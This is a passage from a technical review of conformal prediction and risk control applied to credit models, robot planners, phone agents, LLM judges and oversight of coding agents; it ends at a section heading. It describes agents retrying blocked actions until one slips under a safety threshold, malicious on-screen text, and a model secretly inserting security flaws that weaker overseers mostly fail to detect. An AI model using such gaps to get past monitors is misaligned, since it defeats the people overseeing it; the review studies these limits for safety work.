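That is 4 times the usual amount at L = 0.5, 25 times at 0.8 and 100 times at 0.9. Mahrous and Di Pietro prove that no method with informative prediction sets can improve on this growth rate in the worst case. One of their two algorithms matches it, up to logarithmic factors, when the loss function is well behaved. The other makes fewer assumptions and can need 1/(1−L)³ times as much.

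If L is 1 or more, no method can guarantee both coverage at equilibrium and sets that ever exclude an outcome. For example, there could be two worlds in which an event's frequency closely follows the forecast. The frequency is 0.01 percentage points above the forecast in the first world and 0.01 points below it in the second, but always stays between 0.01% and 99.99%. A thousand cases would not be enough to tell these worlds apart. But repeated retraining slowly pushes the forecast up to 99.99% in the first world and down to 0.01% in the second. To exclude an outcome and still have 90% coverage at equilibrium, a set has to predict that the event happens in the first world and that it doesn't in the second.

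This is a worst-case result that applies only to prediction sets, and some systems with strong feedback may still be predictable. Mahrous and Di Pietro contrast it with Perdomo's 2025 result that probabilities can be calibrated across many groups however strong the feedback is. A forecast of 50% for an event that happens half the time is perfectly calibrated, but a 90% prediction set for that event has to contain both outcomes. For a bank with L above 1, Mahrous and Di Pietro recommend weakening the feedback by limiting how much the forecasts change its decisions, since more data won't help.

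In simulations with L up to 0.7, keeping the coverage shortfall below 2 percentage points took about 107/(1−L)² + 97 cases. That is about 200 cases with no feedback and 1,290 at L = 0.7. The increase is about sixfold, smaller than the theoretical factor of 11, because about 97 of the cases are needed regardless of feedback.

They also tested the method on the credit dataset that Li and colleagues used, with simulated applicants who changed their features in response to the model. As these changes grew, coverage of the ordinary conformal intervals fell well below 90%, while the retrained method stayed close to 90% with wider intervals. But the ordinary intervals used data from before anyone had reacted. The comparison shows that the bank needs fresh data, which it would also get by freezing its current model and recalibrating once. If the bank keeps that model, its intervals have 90% coverage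 for the people who respond to it, wherever the equilibrium is.

That simpler solution works only if people react to the model and not to the prediction sets, which the equilibrium theory also assumes. This assumption is reasonable if the bank only keeps the intervals for its records. But if the bank rejects everyone whose interval is too wide, recalibrating changes who gets a loan, and the bank has the same circular problem as the car.

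An equilibrium can also be a bad outcome. In the example with the 50% default rate, the bank's forecasts are exactly right and retraining would not change them. If the bank had set its interest rates as though only 10% of borrowers would default, the default rate would have been 18%.

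## Language-model agents that plan and call tools

A language-model agent works towards a goal by repeatedly choosing an action, such as moving an object, tapping a button or searching the web, and reading the result. Most of the problems described so far can arise in a single run, because the agent takes many steps, each action changes what it sees next, and a safety system may block some of its actions.

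### A robot that asks for help

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, introduced KnowNo, to their knowledge the first system to use conformal prediction for planning with a language model. Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. KnowNo works as follows:

1. The language model writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the system adds option E, "an option not listed here".
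2. The model answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right. Its probabilities for the five letters serve as scores, because the probability of a whole sentence depends too much on the sentence's length.
3. The prediction set contains every option whose probability meets a conformal threshold.
4. If the set contains one option, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, a person picks the right option from the set, or stops the robot if the right option isn't there.

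With a threshold of 20%, the robot has to ask if the model gives the plastic bowl 55% and the metal bowl 35%, but it goes ahead if the model gives the plastic bowl 90%.

If the person always answers correctly, the robot can choose wrongly only when the set misses the right option, so 85% coverage means at least 85% of plans are right. The researchers also wanted 99% confidence that coverage would reach 85% with the particular calibration sample they drew. With 400 calibration scenarios, this means using the 357th smallest nonconformity score as the threshold instead of the 341st.

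For multi-step tasks, KnowNo treats a whole run as one calibration case and scores it by the lowest probability the model gave to the right option at any step. This is the largest-error method described earlier for robot trajectories. During a new run, the robot can build its prediction sets one step at a time because each set depends only on the threshold and the current options.

This guarantee holds even though the robot's choices affect what it sees next. In the calibration runs, every earlier step was correct. In a new run, as long as each set contains the right option, the robot takes that option, with or without help, and the run continues to resemble the calibration runs. It can diverge from them only after a set omits the right option, and the guarantee already treats any such run as a failure.

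The researchers tested KnowNo on real robots, using Google's PaLM 2-L as the language model:

| Task | Target | Right plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting toy food, KnowNo | 75% | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Sorting toy food, no help | None | 41% | 38% | Never |
| Kitchen tasks, KnowNo | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| Kitchen tasks, no help | None | 62% | 51% | Never |

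The sorting robot asked for help at least once in 92% of its runs. With GPT-3.5, which was biased towards options D and E, the kitchen plans still met the target, but the system had to ask for help in 86% of cases.

The guarantee assumes that new scenarios come from the same distribution as the calibration scenarios, that the text given to the model describes every relevant object, and that the robot can carry out the chosen step. The last assumption often failed in the kitchen, where 87% of plans were right but the robot completed only 76% of tasks.

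It also assumes the person never makes a mistake. Suppose a run has three steps, the robot asks for help at 58% of them, and 5% of the person's answers are wrong. Wrong answers could then cause up to 9% of runs to fail, more than half of the 15% that an 85% target allows for all errors.

The guarantee also does little to limit the error rate among actions nobody checks. In the kitchen, the robot acted without asking in 33% of cases. The guarantee allows errors in 15% of all cases, and if all of those errors were among the unchecked actions, about 45% of the unchecked actions would be wrong. To rule this out, the developer would need selection-conditional coverage for the cases where the set has only one option.

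### Blocking risky actions on a phone

*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies conformal risk control to agents that operate a phone. Before each tap, swipe or typed message, a model called the Guardian gives the proposed action a risk score from 0 to 1. If the score is at or below a threshold, the phone executes the action. Otherwise a second model, the Diagnostician, decides whether to ask the user, make the agent reconsider or abandon the task. Both models receive the user's goal separately from the text on the screen, which makes it harder for a malicious pop-up to replace the goal.

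Conformal risk control counts each harmful step that the phone executes as a loss of 1 and sets the threshold as high as the limit α allows. With 1,075 calibration steps and α = 5%, the threshold may let through at most 52 harmful steps. If the steps are exchangeable, the probability that the next proposed step is both harmful and executed is then at most 5%.

This guarantee limits executed harmful actions as a share of all proposed steps. Feng and colleagues describe a 1% limit as meaning that no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that stronger property. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 steps and the phone executes 100, including 50 harmful ones. The agent meets a 5% limit even though half of the executed steps were harmful. A limit can also be too loose to have any effect. If only 4% of proposed steps are harmful, executing every step meets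 a 5% limit.

CORA's evaluation covered 150 risky tasks in 29 phone apps. Some tasks had a harmful goal, some involved malicious text on the screen, and in others the agent was likely to make a dangerous mistake. The base agent, AutoGLM, used a 9-billion-parameter model, which was also the starting point for the Guardian.

| System | Steps executed | Harmful and executed, share of all steps | Harmful, share of executed steps |
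|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGLM alone | 44% | 3.6% | 6.4% |
| AutoGLM with CORA | 80% | 4.4% | 5.3% |

CORA therefore executed many more steps at a slightly higher overall rate of harm. The paper calls the first column the "goal achievement rate", but it doesn't measure how many tasks the agent finished. In a separate test on 20 harmless tasks, the agent finished 8 with CORA and 6 with an earlier setup, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers also ran GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash on the risky tasks. Fewer than 1% of each model's steps were both harmful and executed, but the models executed only 38% and 43% of their steps, respectively.

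The guarantee covers the Guardian's decision but not what happens after a block. In two tests with the same threshold and a 5% target, harmful actions were executed in 2.42% of steps in the first and 5.67% in the second. The second test also had more executed steps overall (93.3%, compared with 90.0% in the first), probably because it included actions that the Diagnostician allowed after the Guardian blocked them. If so, almost all of those extra actions were harmful.

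### From safe steps to safe tasks

Limiting the average risk per step gives only a weak guarantee for a whole task. The risks can add up, so a 1% limit per step allows up to 20% of twenty-step tasks to include a harmful action. Some harm may also be missing from the calibration data, because CORA's labels depend only on the current screen, the proposed action and the user's goal. For example, copying a password might be labeled harmless even if the agent later pastes it into a message to a stranger.

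Blocking an action also changes the rest of the run, and CORA's training data came from agents that ran without it. Suppose the Guardian stops an agent from opening the user's contacts. The agent might then look for the phone number in old messages, on a screen it would never have reached otherwise. Or it might keep proposing similar actions until one scores below the threshold. A block takes the agent away from the kind of path seen in calibration, whereas a correct answer from a person in KnowNo puts the robot back on one.

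A developer can get a guarantee for the whole task by ending the agent's part at the first blocked action and giving the rest to a person. Until that block, the run is the same as it would have been without the Guardian. Each task counts as one case, with a loss of 1 if the agent takes a harmful action before the first block and 0 otherwise. Raising the threshold can only lengthen the agent's part, so it never lowers this loss. Conformal risk control can therefore limit the share of tasks in which the agent does harm. Conf-Guard handles chatbot conversations in much the same way.

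This protection makes an agent less likely to finish long tasks without handing over. If the Guardian has an independent 10% chance of blocking each step, the agent finishes only 12% of twenty-step tasks without handing over. To let the agent continue after a block, the developer would need calibration runs with the Guardian switched on. Each new threshold would change those runs, so the developer would have to loosen the threshold gradually, as the bank did with its approval rule.

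Feng and colleagues put all the steps from a task together in either the calibration or the test data, and leave stronger guarantees for long runs to future work.

### Choosing when to pay for a better model

A developer may also want to limit how often an agent calls an expensive model. In *Conformal Constrained Policy Optimization for Cost-Effective LLM Agents*, Si, Jang and colleagues (2025) train a policy that manages two models answering a question. In each round, a small model writes out its reasoning and an answer, then GPT-4o judges the answer and gives a short correction if needed. This is fairly cheap because most of the text GPT-4o processes is input, and providers charge less for input than for output. The policy can accept either model's answer or start another round, with a maximum of four rounds.

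The policy gives each of these actions a probability, and the system takes every action whose probability is at least κ. It can therefore return several answers to the same question. During training, the policy learns to reduce cost while a version of adaptive conformal inference adjusts κ after each question. A miss lowers κ, so the system takes more actions on the next question, and a success raises it. The adjustments shrink over time. (The published formula has the opposite sign, which would make the system take fewer actions after a miss and is presumably a misprint.)

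The guarantee again applies to the long-run average. With the step sizes used in the experiments, the average miss rate over T updates differs from α by an amount of order T^(−0.4), even if someone chooses the questions to make the method fail. If the constant is 1, the difference is about 5 percentage points after 2,000 updates. If the questions are independent draws from one distribution and the policy stabilizes, coverage converges to the target.

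But this average includes all the early versions of the policy, and the user gets only the last one. Si and colleagues therefore freeze the final policy and choose κ again on 200 held-out questions. Each question counts as one case however many rounds it takes, and lowering κ can only add answers, so ordinary conformal calibration works. With 200 cases, realised coverage has a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points.

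Unusually, a question counts as covered here if the system returns the right answer or if no sequence of actions could have produced it. If neither model ever finds the right answer to 15% of questions, the system could have 90% coverage while returning the right answer to only 75% of all questions. The system also returned two or three answers per question on average, so the user still had to choose.

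These are the costs in cents for 200 test questions with a 90% target. HotpotQA has questions that require combining several facts, and MMLU has multiple-choice exam questions:

| Questions and small model | Policy and κ trained together | Policy trained first, κ added (cheaper of two versions) | Fixed confidence thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, LLaMA-2-7B | 6.6 | 7.5 | 9.2 |
| HotpotQA, LLaMA-3.2-3B | 7.1 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
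| MMLU, LLaMA-2-7B | 7.9 | 19.1 | 17.0 |
| MMLU, LLaMA-3.2-3B | 10.8 | 11.8 | 16.1 |

All these systems had coverage between 88% and 93%. Training the policy and threshold together cut costs by 8–12% compared with the next column in three of the settings, and by 58% in the fourth. With an 80% target on HotpotQA and LLaMA-2-7B, joint training cost the same as fixed thresholds.

Having GPT-4o check short answers saved far more than the training did. GPT-4o cost 827 cents when it answered the HotpotQA questions itself and decided when to stop. The researchers also treated the small model as free to run in this comparison.

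### How well agents predict their own success

KnowNo, CORA and the two-model system all use scores from language models, and their guarantees hold even if those scores are poor. But poor scores lead to more questions, more blocked actions or more answers to choose from. So it matters a great deal whether an agent can accurately predict when it is likely to fail.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested this on 100 difficult programming tasks with GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. One agent attempted each task, and other agents built on the same model estimated its chance of success. One group estimated before the attempt, another after reading the finished code, and a third was told to look for bugs in the finished code before estimating.

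| Model | Actual success | Estimate before | Estimate after | Estimate after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

All the estimates were much too high, and they barely separated good code from bad. A common measure of this separation is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The estimates that the three models made after reading the code scored only 0.58, 0.51 and 0.55. Estimates made before the attempt ranked the tasks slightly better for all three models, but with only 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance.

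Asking agents for their chance of success during a run didn't help much either. The estimates from GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude usually fell as the work went on, but by similar amounts in successful and failed runs. Requiring the models to agree wouldn't have helped. Before the attempts, all three models made the same prediction of success or failure for 87% of tasks, and only 13% of these shared predictions were right.

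The estimating agents could read the code but not run it. An agent that can run its own tests may judge its work better.

Recalibration can correct the average without making the estimates more useful. For GPT-5.2-Codex, a standard correction reduced the calibration error to 0.01, compared with 0.30 with the instruction to find bugs. But the correction keeps the same ranking of tasks, so the corrected estimates are close to a forecast of a 35% chance of success for every task.

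Risk control has the same problem. Suppose a company automatically accepts code when the agent's estimate is above a threshold, and wants to accept bad code on at most 5% of all tasks. If the agent succeeds 27% of the time and its estimates contain no information, the company can accept only about 7% of the code, and 73% of what it accepts will still be bad.

### Tools that raise or lower confidence

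The tools an agent uses can also affect its confidence. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, with and without tools on questions it got wrong every time. On HotpotQA, its average confidence in these wrong answers was 86% without tools, 91% with a search engine, and 97% after training to use the search engine. On a set of competition mathematics problems, its confidence was 97% without tools, 92% with a code interpreter, and 87% after training to use one.

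Xuan and colleagues suggest that this is because faulty code often produces an error message, while a search nearly always returns something. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the tool, because the search questions were about facts and the code questions were about mathematics. The model also got fewer mathematics problems right when it was simply told to use code, so it may have become less confident because it was struggling with the tool. Even after training, it was far too confident about its wrong answers in mathematics.

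### Training on task outcomes

Developers can reward an agent for stating an accurate confidence. A natural reward gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then subtracts the squared difference between the stated confidence and those points. An agent that has a 20% chance of being right and says so has an expected reward of 0.2 − 0.16 = 0.04. It could get almost as much by giving a wrong answer with zero confidence, so it has little reason to attempt hard questions. When Xuan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B this way, its calibration error on a set of short factual questions fell to 0.03, but its accuracy fell from 35% to 21%.

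They therefore designed a reward that is always at least 1 for a right answer and never above 0 for a wrong one. Trying now earns the agent in the example at least 0.2 points on average. On the factual questions, this reward left accuracy about the same and reduced calibration error from 0.61 to 0.19 for the 3-billion-parameter model and from 0.44 to 0.15 for a 7-billion-parameter one. Both models are small, and the researchers don't know whether these effects change with scale.

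Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained an agent to predict at every step whether the whole task would succeed. The agent, based on Qwen2.5-7B, did household tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation. It made six attempts at each training task, and the outcome of each attempt was the label for every step in it.

The agent's calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the exact reward, while its success rate stayed at about 20%. Much of the drop in calibration error came from learning that success was rare. Failed attempts lasted longer, so only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts. An agent that stated 5.7% confidence at every step would have had almost no calibration error.

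But training also made the agent's early confidence a better predictor of success. Among the 10% of early steps where it was most confident, 56–66% belonged to attempts that succeeded, compared with 49% before training. Most of this gain came from recognizing sooner which tasks it would fail. Training didn't clearly improve its ability to tell good attempts at the same task from bad ones. An operator could use the agent's confidence to decide which tasks to give to a person, but it would be much less useful for deciding when to interrupt. In a second text game, TextWorld, training helped the agent distinguish between attempts in the first few steps, but the advantage disappeared over the full run.

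### Confidence compared with counting steps

An agent that is still working after 40 steps is probably stuck. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares agents' stated confidence with a statistical model that predicts success from the step number alone.

These are the AUROCs in ALFWorld, where each run could last up to 50 steps:

| Prediction of success | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
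|---|---|---|
| Agent's stated confidence | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| Stated confidence after recalibration | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Product of the agent's confidence in each step so far | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Step number alone | 0.76 | 0.77 |

The Llama agent's confidence was worse than guessing because it tended to be higher in runs that failed. Recalibration reduced that agent's calibration error from 0.65 to almost zero, but only by replacing its estimates with a nearly constant value. An operator deciding when to step in would have done better by counting steps than by relying on either agent's confidence.

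The results were different on HotpotQA, where runs were much shorter. Gemini 3.1 Pro took 2.7 steps on average, so the step number barely helped predict success. The model's stated confidence ranked its runs better than the step number did, but was much too high. For Qwen2.5-32B on the same questions, neither method was clearly better.

In all four tests, overconfidence was worse late in a run. With Qwen3.5-9B in ALFWorld, average confidence was 12 percentage points too low over the first ten steps and 42 points too high over the last ten. Successful runs usually finished early, so most runs that reached the last ten steps were going to fail, and the agent's confidence didn't reflect this. An average over the whole run can hide such errors because they partly cancel. On HotpotQA, applying one correction to all of Qwen2.5-32B's estimates reduced the overall calibration error from 0.125 to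 0.028 but left the late estimates almost as overconfident as before. A separate correction for late steps would fix this if there were enough long runs to calibrate on.

An agent can also make a mistake without any visible drop in confidence. In the Qwen3.5-9B runs that contained an error, the first error came about a third of the way through on average. The agent's average confidence in the mistaken action was 86%, but only 10% of those runs succeeded.

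The long runs in this comparison all came from small open models, while Lin and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on short ones. Even the ranking of the methods changed across models and tasks, so a developer using a newer or larger agent would have to measure its confidence again on full-length runs.

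## Oversight by automated judges and human reviewers

If an agent can't reliably predict its own failures, something or someone else has to check its work. Checking everything by hand is usually too expensive, so many developers have a language model do most of the checking and send only the doubtful cases to a person. A statistical guarantee can cover the cases the model decides, but it doesn't cover the person's decisions on the remaining cases, which tend to be harder.

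### When to accept a judge's verdict

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, study language models that act as judges, comparing two answers to a question and picking the one that people would prefer. Their aim is that, among the comparisons the judge settles, it agrees with the human choice at least 1−α of the time. This is a selection-conditional guarantee like the one the chemist needed for the compounds labelled "active". The method works as follows:

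1. Ask the judge for its preference five times, each time showing it a different set of examples of people's past choices. If it gives the first answer 90%, 80%, 85%, 60% and 70%, its confidence in that answer is the average, 77%.
2. Start with a very strict confidence threshold. Among the n calibration comparisons that meet it, count the number k on which the judge disagreed with people.
3. Compute an upper bound on the true disagreement rate, which is the largest R for which P(Bin(n, R) ≤ k) ≥ δ. Here Bin(n, R) is the number of disagreements in n cases if each has probability R, and δ is the allowed chance of a bad threshold.
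4. If the bound is at most α, lower the threshold a little and test again. Stop at the first failure and keep the last threshold that passed.

Suppose α = 0.2 and δ = 0.1. If the judge disagrees with people on 12 of the 100 comparisons above one threshold, the bound is about 17% and the threshold passes. If a lower threshold includes 200 comparisons with 34 disagreements, the observed rate is 17%, but the bound is about 21%, so the threshold fails.

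The fixed order matters because picking the best-looking threshold would bring back the winner's curse. When the list is fixed in advance, the method can end on a bad threshold only if the first bad one on the list passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ. The strictest threshold must also admit enough cases, because with these settings even a judge that never disagreed with people would need 11 comparisons to pass.

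Several judges can form a cascade, in which a cheap model goes first and passes the comparisons it is unsure of to a stronger one. Jung and colleagues calibrate each judge's threshold on the cases that earlier judges passed along. With three judges, each threshold is allowed a failure probability of δ/3, so by the union bound all three judges have disagreement rates of at most α with probability at least 1−δ. The cascade's overall disagreement rate is then also at most α, because it is a weighted average of the three judges' rates.

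They used Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. These are the results over 1,000 random splits of the data with δ = 0.1:

| Comparisons | Agreement target | Share judged | Splits that met the target | Splits that met it with GPT-4 and no upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries (TL;DR) | 90% | 55.7% | 90.8% | 47.5% |
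| Chatbot answers (ChatArena) | 85% | 63.2% | 91.0% | 54.4% |
| Chatbot answers (Auto-J) | 80% | 42.6% | 90.2% | 56.5% |

The last column simply uses the lowest threshold at which observed disagreement is below α, and about half of the splits miss the target.

The confidence estimate, called Simulated Annotators, also helped. On one dataset it reduced GPT-4's calibration error from 0.217 to 0.095. When the researchers replaced the people's choices in the examples with coin flips, the error still fell to 0.113, so most of the gain seems to have come from averaging over several prompts rather than from imitating different people.

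### Later judges

Asking a judge to choose among many answers makes its confidence less informative. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, compared pairs of confidence thresholds and counted how often the judge agreed with people less at the stricter one. For one 72-billion-parameter judge of summaries, this happened in 14% of pairs with five candidate answers and 34% with twenty. A useless confidence score would give about 50%. The threshold test is still valid, because its proof doesn't require agreement to rise with confidence, but it may stop early and leave most cases unjudged.

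Their repair first uses conformal prediction to make a shortlist, then lets the judge pick from it or abstain. This kept the figure at or below 8%. If the shortlist and the final choice are each allowed a 10% error rate, the guaranteed agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. The guarantee also assumes that the shortlist doesn't miss more often when the judge is more confident. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) instead evaluates uncertain cases in a second way before abstaining, and its observed error rate stayed within the target in every test.

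*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) uses a weaker guarantee to try to accept more cases. Its error limit holds on average over calibration samples, while Jung and colleagues' limit holds with high probability for the sample drawn. With α = 0.1 and 200 accepted calibration cases, SCOPE allows 19 errors, while Jung and colleagues' test allows 14. SCOPE also has the judge compare each pair of answers in both orders and averages the results. If the judge's preference for an answer is 90% when it comes first and 30% when it comes second, the average is 60%, and SCOPE treats the case as uncertain.

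In the experiments, about 9.7–9.9% of accepted judgments were wrong, against a limit of 10%. But the theorem can't be true for every judge. A judge that is wrong 15% of the time, however confident it is, is a counterexample. SCOPE accepts cases whenever the ten most confident calibration judgments are all right, which happens in about 20% of calibration samples, and 15% of the judgments it then accepts are wrong. Abstaining in the other samples doesn't reduce the error rate among accepted cases. Jung and colleagues' guarantee avoids this problem because it allows a bad threshold with probability δ.

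### Agreement, correctness and the cases left over

All these methods treat the human choice as the right answer. In one comparison from *Trust or Escalate*, the question is who Nikola Tesla was, and the two answers are "A great electrical engineer" and a longer biography that refers to Tesla as a woman. The judge and every annotator preferred the biography. That preference may be reasonable, but the judge's verdict counts as correct under the guarantee whether or not anyone noticed the mistake.

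The judge tended to leave the contentious cases to people. With a 90% target on ChatArena, an average of 90% of annotators agreed with the majority on the cases the cascade settled, compared with 82% on those it left to people. This is sensible, but it means that human reviewers get the cases on which people disagree most.

Jung and colleagues also calibrated on answers from one group of chatbots and tested on answers from others. With an 80% target, the cascade still met that target in 90.8% of splits and judged 72.1% of cases, but with a 90% target it judged only 31.8%. This shift is realistic but mild, since all the comparisons came from the same dataset. The test didn't include chatbots trained against the judge, and such training can make the judge's errors much more common.

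### Adjusting caution after each loss

An agent takes many actions in a row, and its overseers may be less capable than it is. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) introduces a method for overseeing such agents, called Calibrated Collective Oversight. It uses Conformal Decision Theory, which adjusts a parameter after each observed loss.

At each step, the agent proposes several actions and gives each a utility U(a). One of them is a cautious baseline a₀, such as doing nothing. Each overseer i gives every action a score qᵢ(a), and the penalty on an action is how far its scores depart from the baseline's:

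Δ(a) = Σ |qᵢ(a) − qᵢ(a₀)|.

The system takes the action with the highest U(a) − λΔ(a), observes the resulting loss ℓ, and adds η(ℓ − α) to λ. This is the usual update with the sign reversed, because a higher λ here means more caution.

Suppose a coding agent offers a minimal patch as its baseline, with utility 0.2. A moderate patch has utility 0.5 and penalty 0.1, and a thorough one has utility 0.9 and penalty 0.8. At λ = 0.4, the system chooses the thorough patch, which scores 0.58 against 0.46 for the moderate one. With η = 0.3 and α = 0.1, λ rises to 0.67 if the thorough patch turns out to be harmful, and the system would then choose the moderate patch. After four harmless decisions, λ falls to 0.55 and the system would choose the thorough patch again.

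Overseers don't have to agree on what the agent should do. But because the penalty uses an absolute value, an action that every overseer considers safer than the baseline gets the same penalty as one they consider more dangerous by the same amount.

Let λ̄ be a level of caution at which the baseline always wins. If the baseline never causes a loss, λ̄ is a safe setting and Conformal Decision Theory's bound applies. If the starting value λ₀ is at most λ̄ + η, the average loss over the first T decisions exceeds α by at most [(λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1]/T. In the example, the baseline beats both other patches once λ reaches 3, so starting from λ₀ = 0, the average loss over 300 decisions is at most 3.7 percentage points above α.

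The bound depends heavily on the overseers. If they gave the thorough patch a penalty of only 0.01, λ̄ would be 70 and the extra term would be 78 points, so the bound would guarantee almost nothing over 300 decisions. If they couldn't tell the patch from the baseline, no amount of caution would stop the system from choosing it.

### Meeting the target without much help from the overseers

Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 real software issues. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a low-effort, a medium and a thorough patch for each issue. About half the time, it had secret instructions to put a security flaw in the thorough patch. A weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, saw four random files from the project and scored each patch in ten calls.

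The last column below is calculated from their figures. It gives the expected share of issues solved by ignoring the overseers and choosing randomly between the thorough and low-effort patches, with odds set to produce the same rate of flawed patches.

| Rule | Flawed patches chosen | Issues solved | Issues solved by random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the low-effort patch | 0% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
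| Collective oversight, α = 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| Collective oversight, α = 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| Collective oversight, α = 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| Always the thorough patch | 55.0% | 29.0% | 29.0% |

The method kept close to its targets, but the overseers' scores added only about one to four solved issues out of 300. At α = 5%, the system made a poor tradeoff, solving seven more issues than the low-effort patches did while letting through 15 flawed patches. The experiment is good evidence that the controller can keep an average near a chosen target, but much weaker evidence that the overseers could recognize the flaws.

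The controller also adapted quickly. When the researchers raised the chance of secret instructions from 20% to 80% partway through, it chose flawed patches 6.1% of the time during the 80% period, against a target of 5%. A majority vote among the overseers, with a threshold that also adjusted to past losses, chose them 18.2% of the time.

In a second experiment, an agent played a text game with many chances to lie, steal or hurt people. With a 10% target, violations averaged 10.9%, about half the rate without oversight, and the agent's reward was only slightly lower. But a language model detected the violations that the controller learned from, so the real rate depends on how accurate that model was.

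### Losses seen late or never

The researchers in the software experiment knew at once which patches contained a flaw, but a company might find out months later, after the agent has made thousands of other decisions.

Overman and Bayati prove that if every loss is observed within D decisions, the bound after T decisions grows by D/T. A delay of up to 30 decisions therefore adds 10 percentage points after 300 decisions, but 0.3 points after 10,000. Random errors in the observed losses also average out over time, provided they are as likely to be too high as too low.

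Losses that nobody ever sees are a more serious problem. Suppose reviewers notice only 40% of harmful actions and record the rest as harmless. The controller holds the recorded average at 10%, so the true average can be 25%. More data won't help, because each missed loss makes the controller less cautious. Overman and Bayati's bound for errors biased in one direction includes a term as large as the biggest possible error, which here is 1, so the bound doesn't exclude any value of the true average.

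A company could instead thoroughly investigate a random 10% of decisions and update λ only after those. Because the sample is random, its average loss reflects the average over all decisions, but the controller takes about ten times as many decisions to adapt. Investigating only the decisions that drew a complaint would not work, because it would miss harm that nobody complains about.

Overman and Bayati acknowledge that even with perfect observation, the method isn't well suited to very rare catastrophes, because it can adjust to a loss only after one has been observed.

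### What people do with a prediction set

Most of these systems eventually refer a case to a person, often with a list of options. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) tested whether conformal sets help. They preregistered their main analysis and randomly assigned 450 people to one of three tasks and one of three conditions. The tasks were to identify an object in a photograph shown for about a fifth of a second, the emotion in an online comment, or the type of thing that a name refers to. Participants got no help, the model's three most likely labels, or a conformal set with about the same coverage as those three labels.

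People given conformal sets were more accurate than people given three labels in all three tasks (p = 0.01, 0.02 and 0.0008). On the emotion task, their accuracy was 59.1%, compared with 55.4% for people given three labels. The conformal sets were smaller, with 1.7 to 2.5 labels on average, and their size indicated how uncertain the model was. The trial can't separate the effects of these two advantages. The conformal sets had no consistent effect on speed.

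On the emotion task, the model's top guess was right 67.2% of the time, so people with its help did worse than the model alone. The same was true of the task with names. On the photographs, people beat the model even without help, but they tended to do worse with its sets than without them on the kinds of object it recognized badly.

The emotion task also shows that high coverage does not ensure good decisions. The sets contained the right answer 91.8% of the time, but in about a third of all cases, people chose a wrong answer even though the set included the right one. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) simulates an ideal expert who picks the right label whenever the set contains it, which makes accuracy equal to coverage for every class. The guarantee for the robot that asks for help relies on a similar assumption. Participants in the emotion task were not specialists,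 and a doctor might do better with a set of diagnoses. But the participants also saw the correct answer after every response, which gave them a chance to learn when to trust the sets. Few people get that feedback at work.

*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* describes several other studies in which people used prediction sets in quite different ways. In a 2024 image-labelling experiment by Zhang and colleagues, some participants decided on a label first and then checked whether it was in the set, while others used the set to narrow their options before looking closely. Straitouri and Rodriguez found in 2023 that people were more accurate when they had to choose from the set. Clinicians interviewed for a 2022 study described using sets to rule dangerous conditions in or out.

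### No single best way to use a set

The same 2025 paper argues that this variety is to be expected, because a prediction set doesn't determine which action gives the best average result. The set doesn't indicate which of its members are more likely.

Suppose a doctor initially gives diseases A, B and C probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and a 95% conformal set for a patient contains only B and C. She might keep the relative odds of B and C and split 95% between them, which gives B 63% and C 32%. Or she might treat them as equally likely and give each 50%. If treating C is worthwhile only when its probability is above 40%, she would treat it under the second method but not the first.

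Neither method is right in general. The first assumes that coverage is 95% for this set, which marginal coverage doesn't guarantee. With a record of past sets and diagnoses, she could look up how often patients with this exact set had C, but she would then be using a probability and would hardly be using the coverage guarantee. The max-min rule gives a definite answer, but only for someone who wants protection from the worst case.

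The problem is harder when the reviewer has information that the model lacks. For example, a model may have only a photograph of a patient's skin, while the doctor also hears that the mark has changed quickly. If the model gives melanoma a calibrated probability of 20%, and such a change is six times as common with melanoma as without it, she can update the odds from 1:4 to 6:4, or a probability of 60%. This works only if the change tells her something that the photograph doesn't already show. If the model gives her a set of possible diagnoses instead, she has no probability to update.

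The paper doesn't conclude that people should stop using prediction sets. People often misuse probabilities too, and Cresswell and colleagues found a real benefit without telling participants which strategy to follow. But the benefit has to be measured for each kind of user and decision, because it can't be derived from coverage.

### When more review lowers safety

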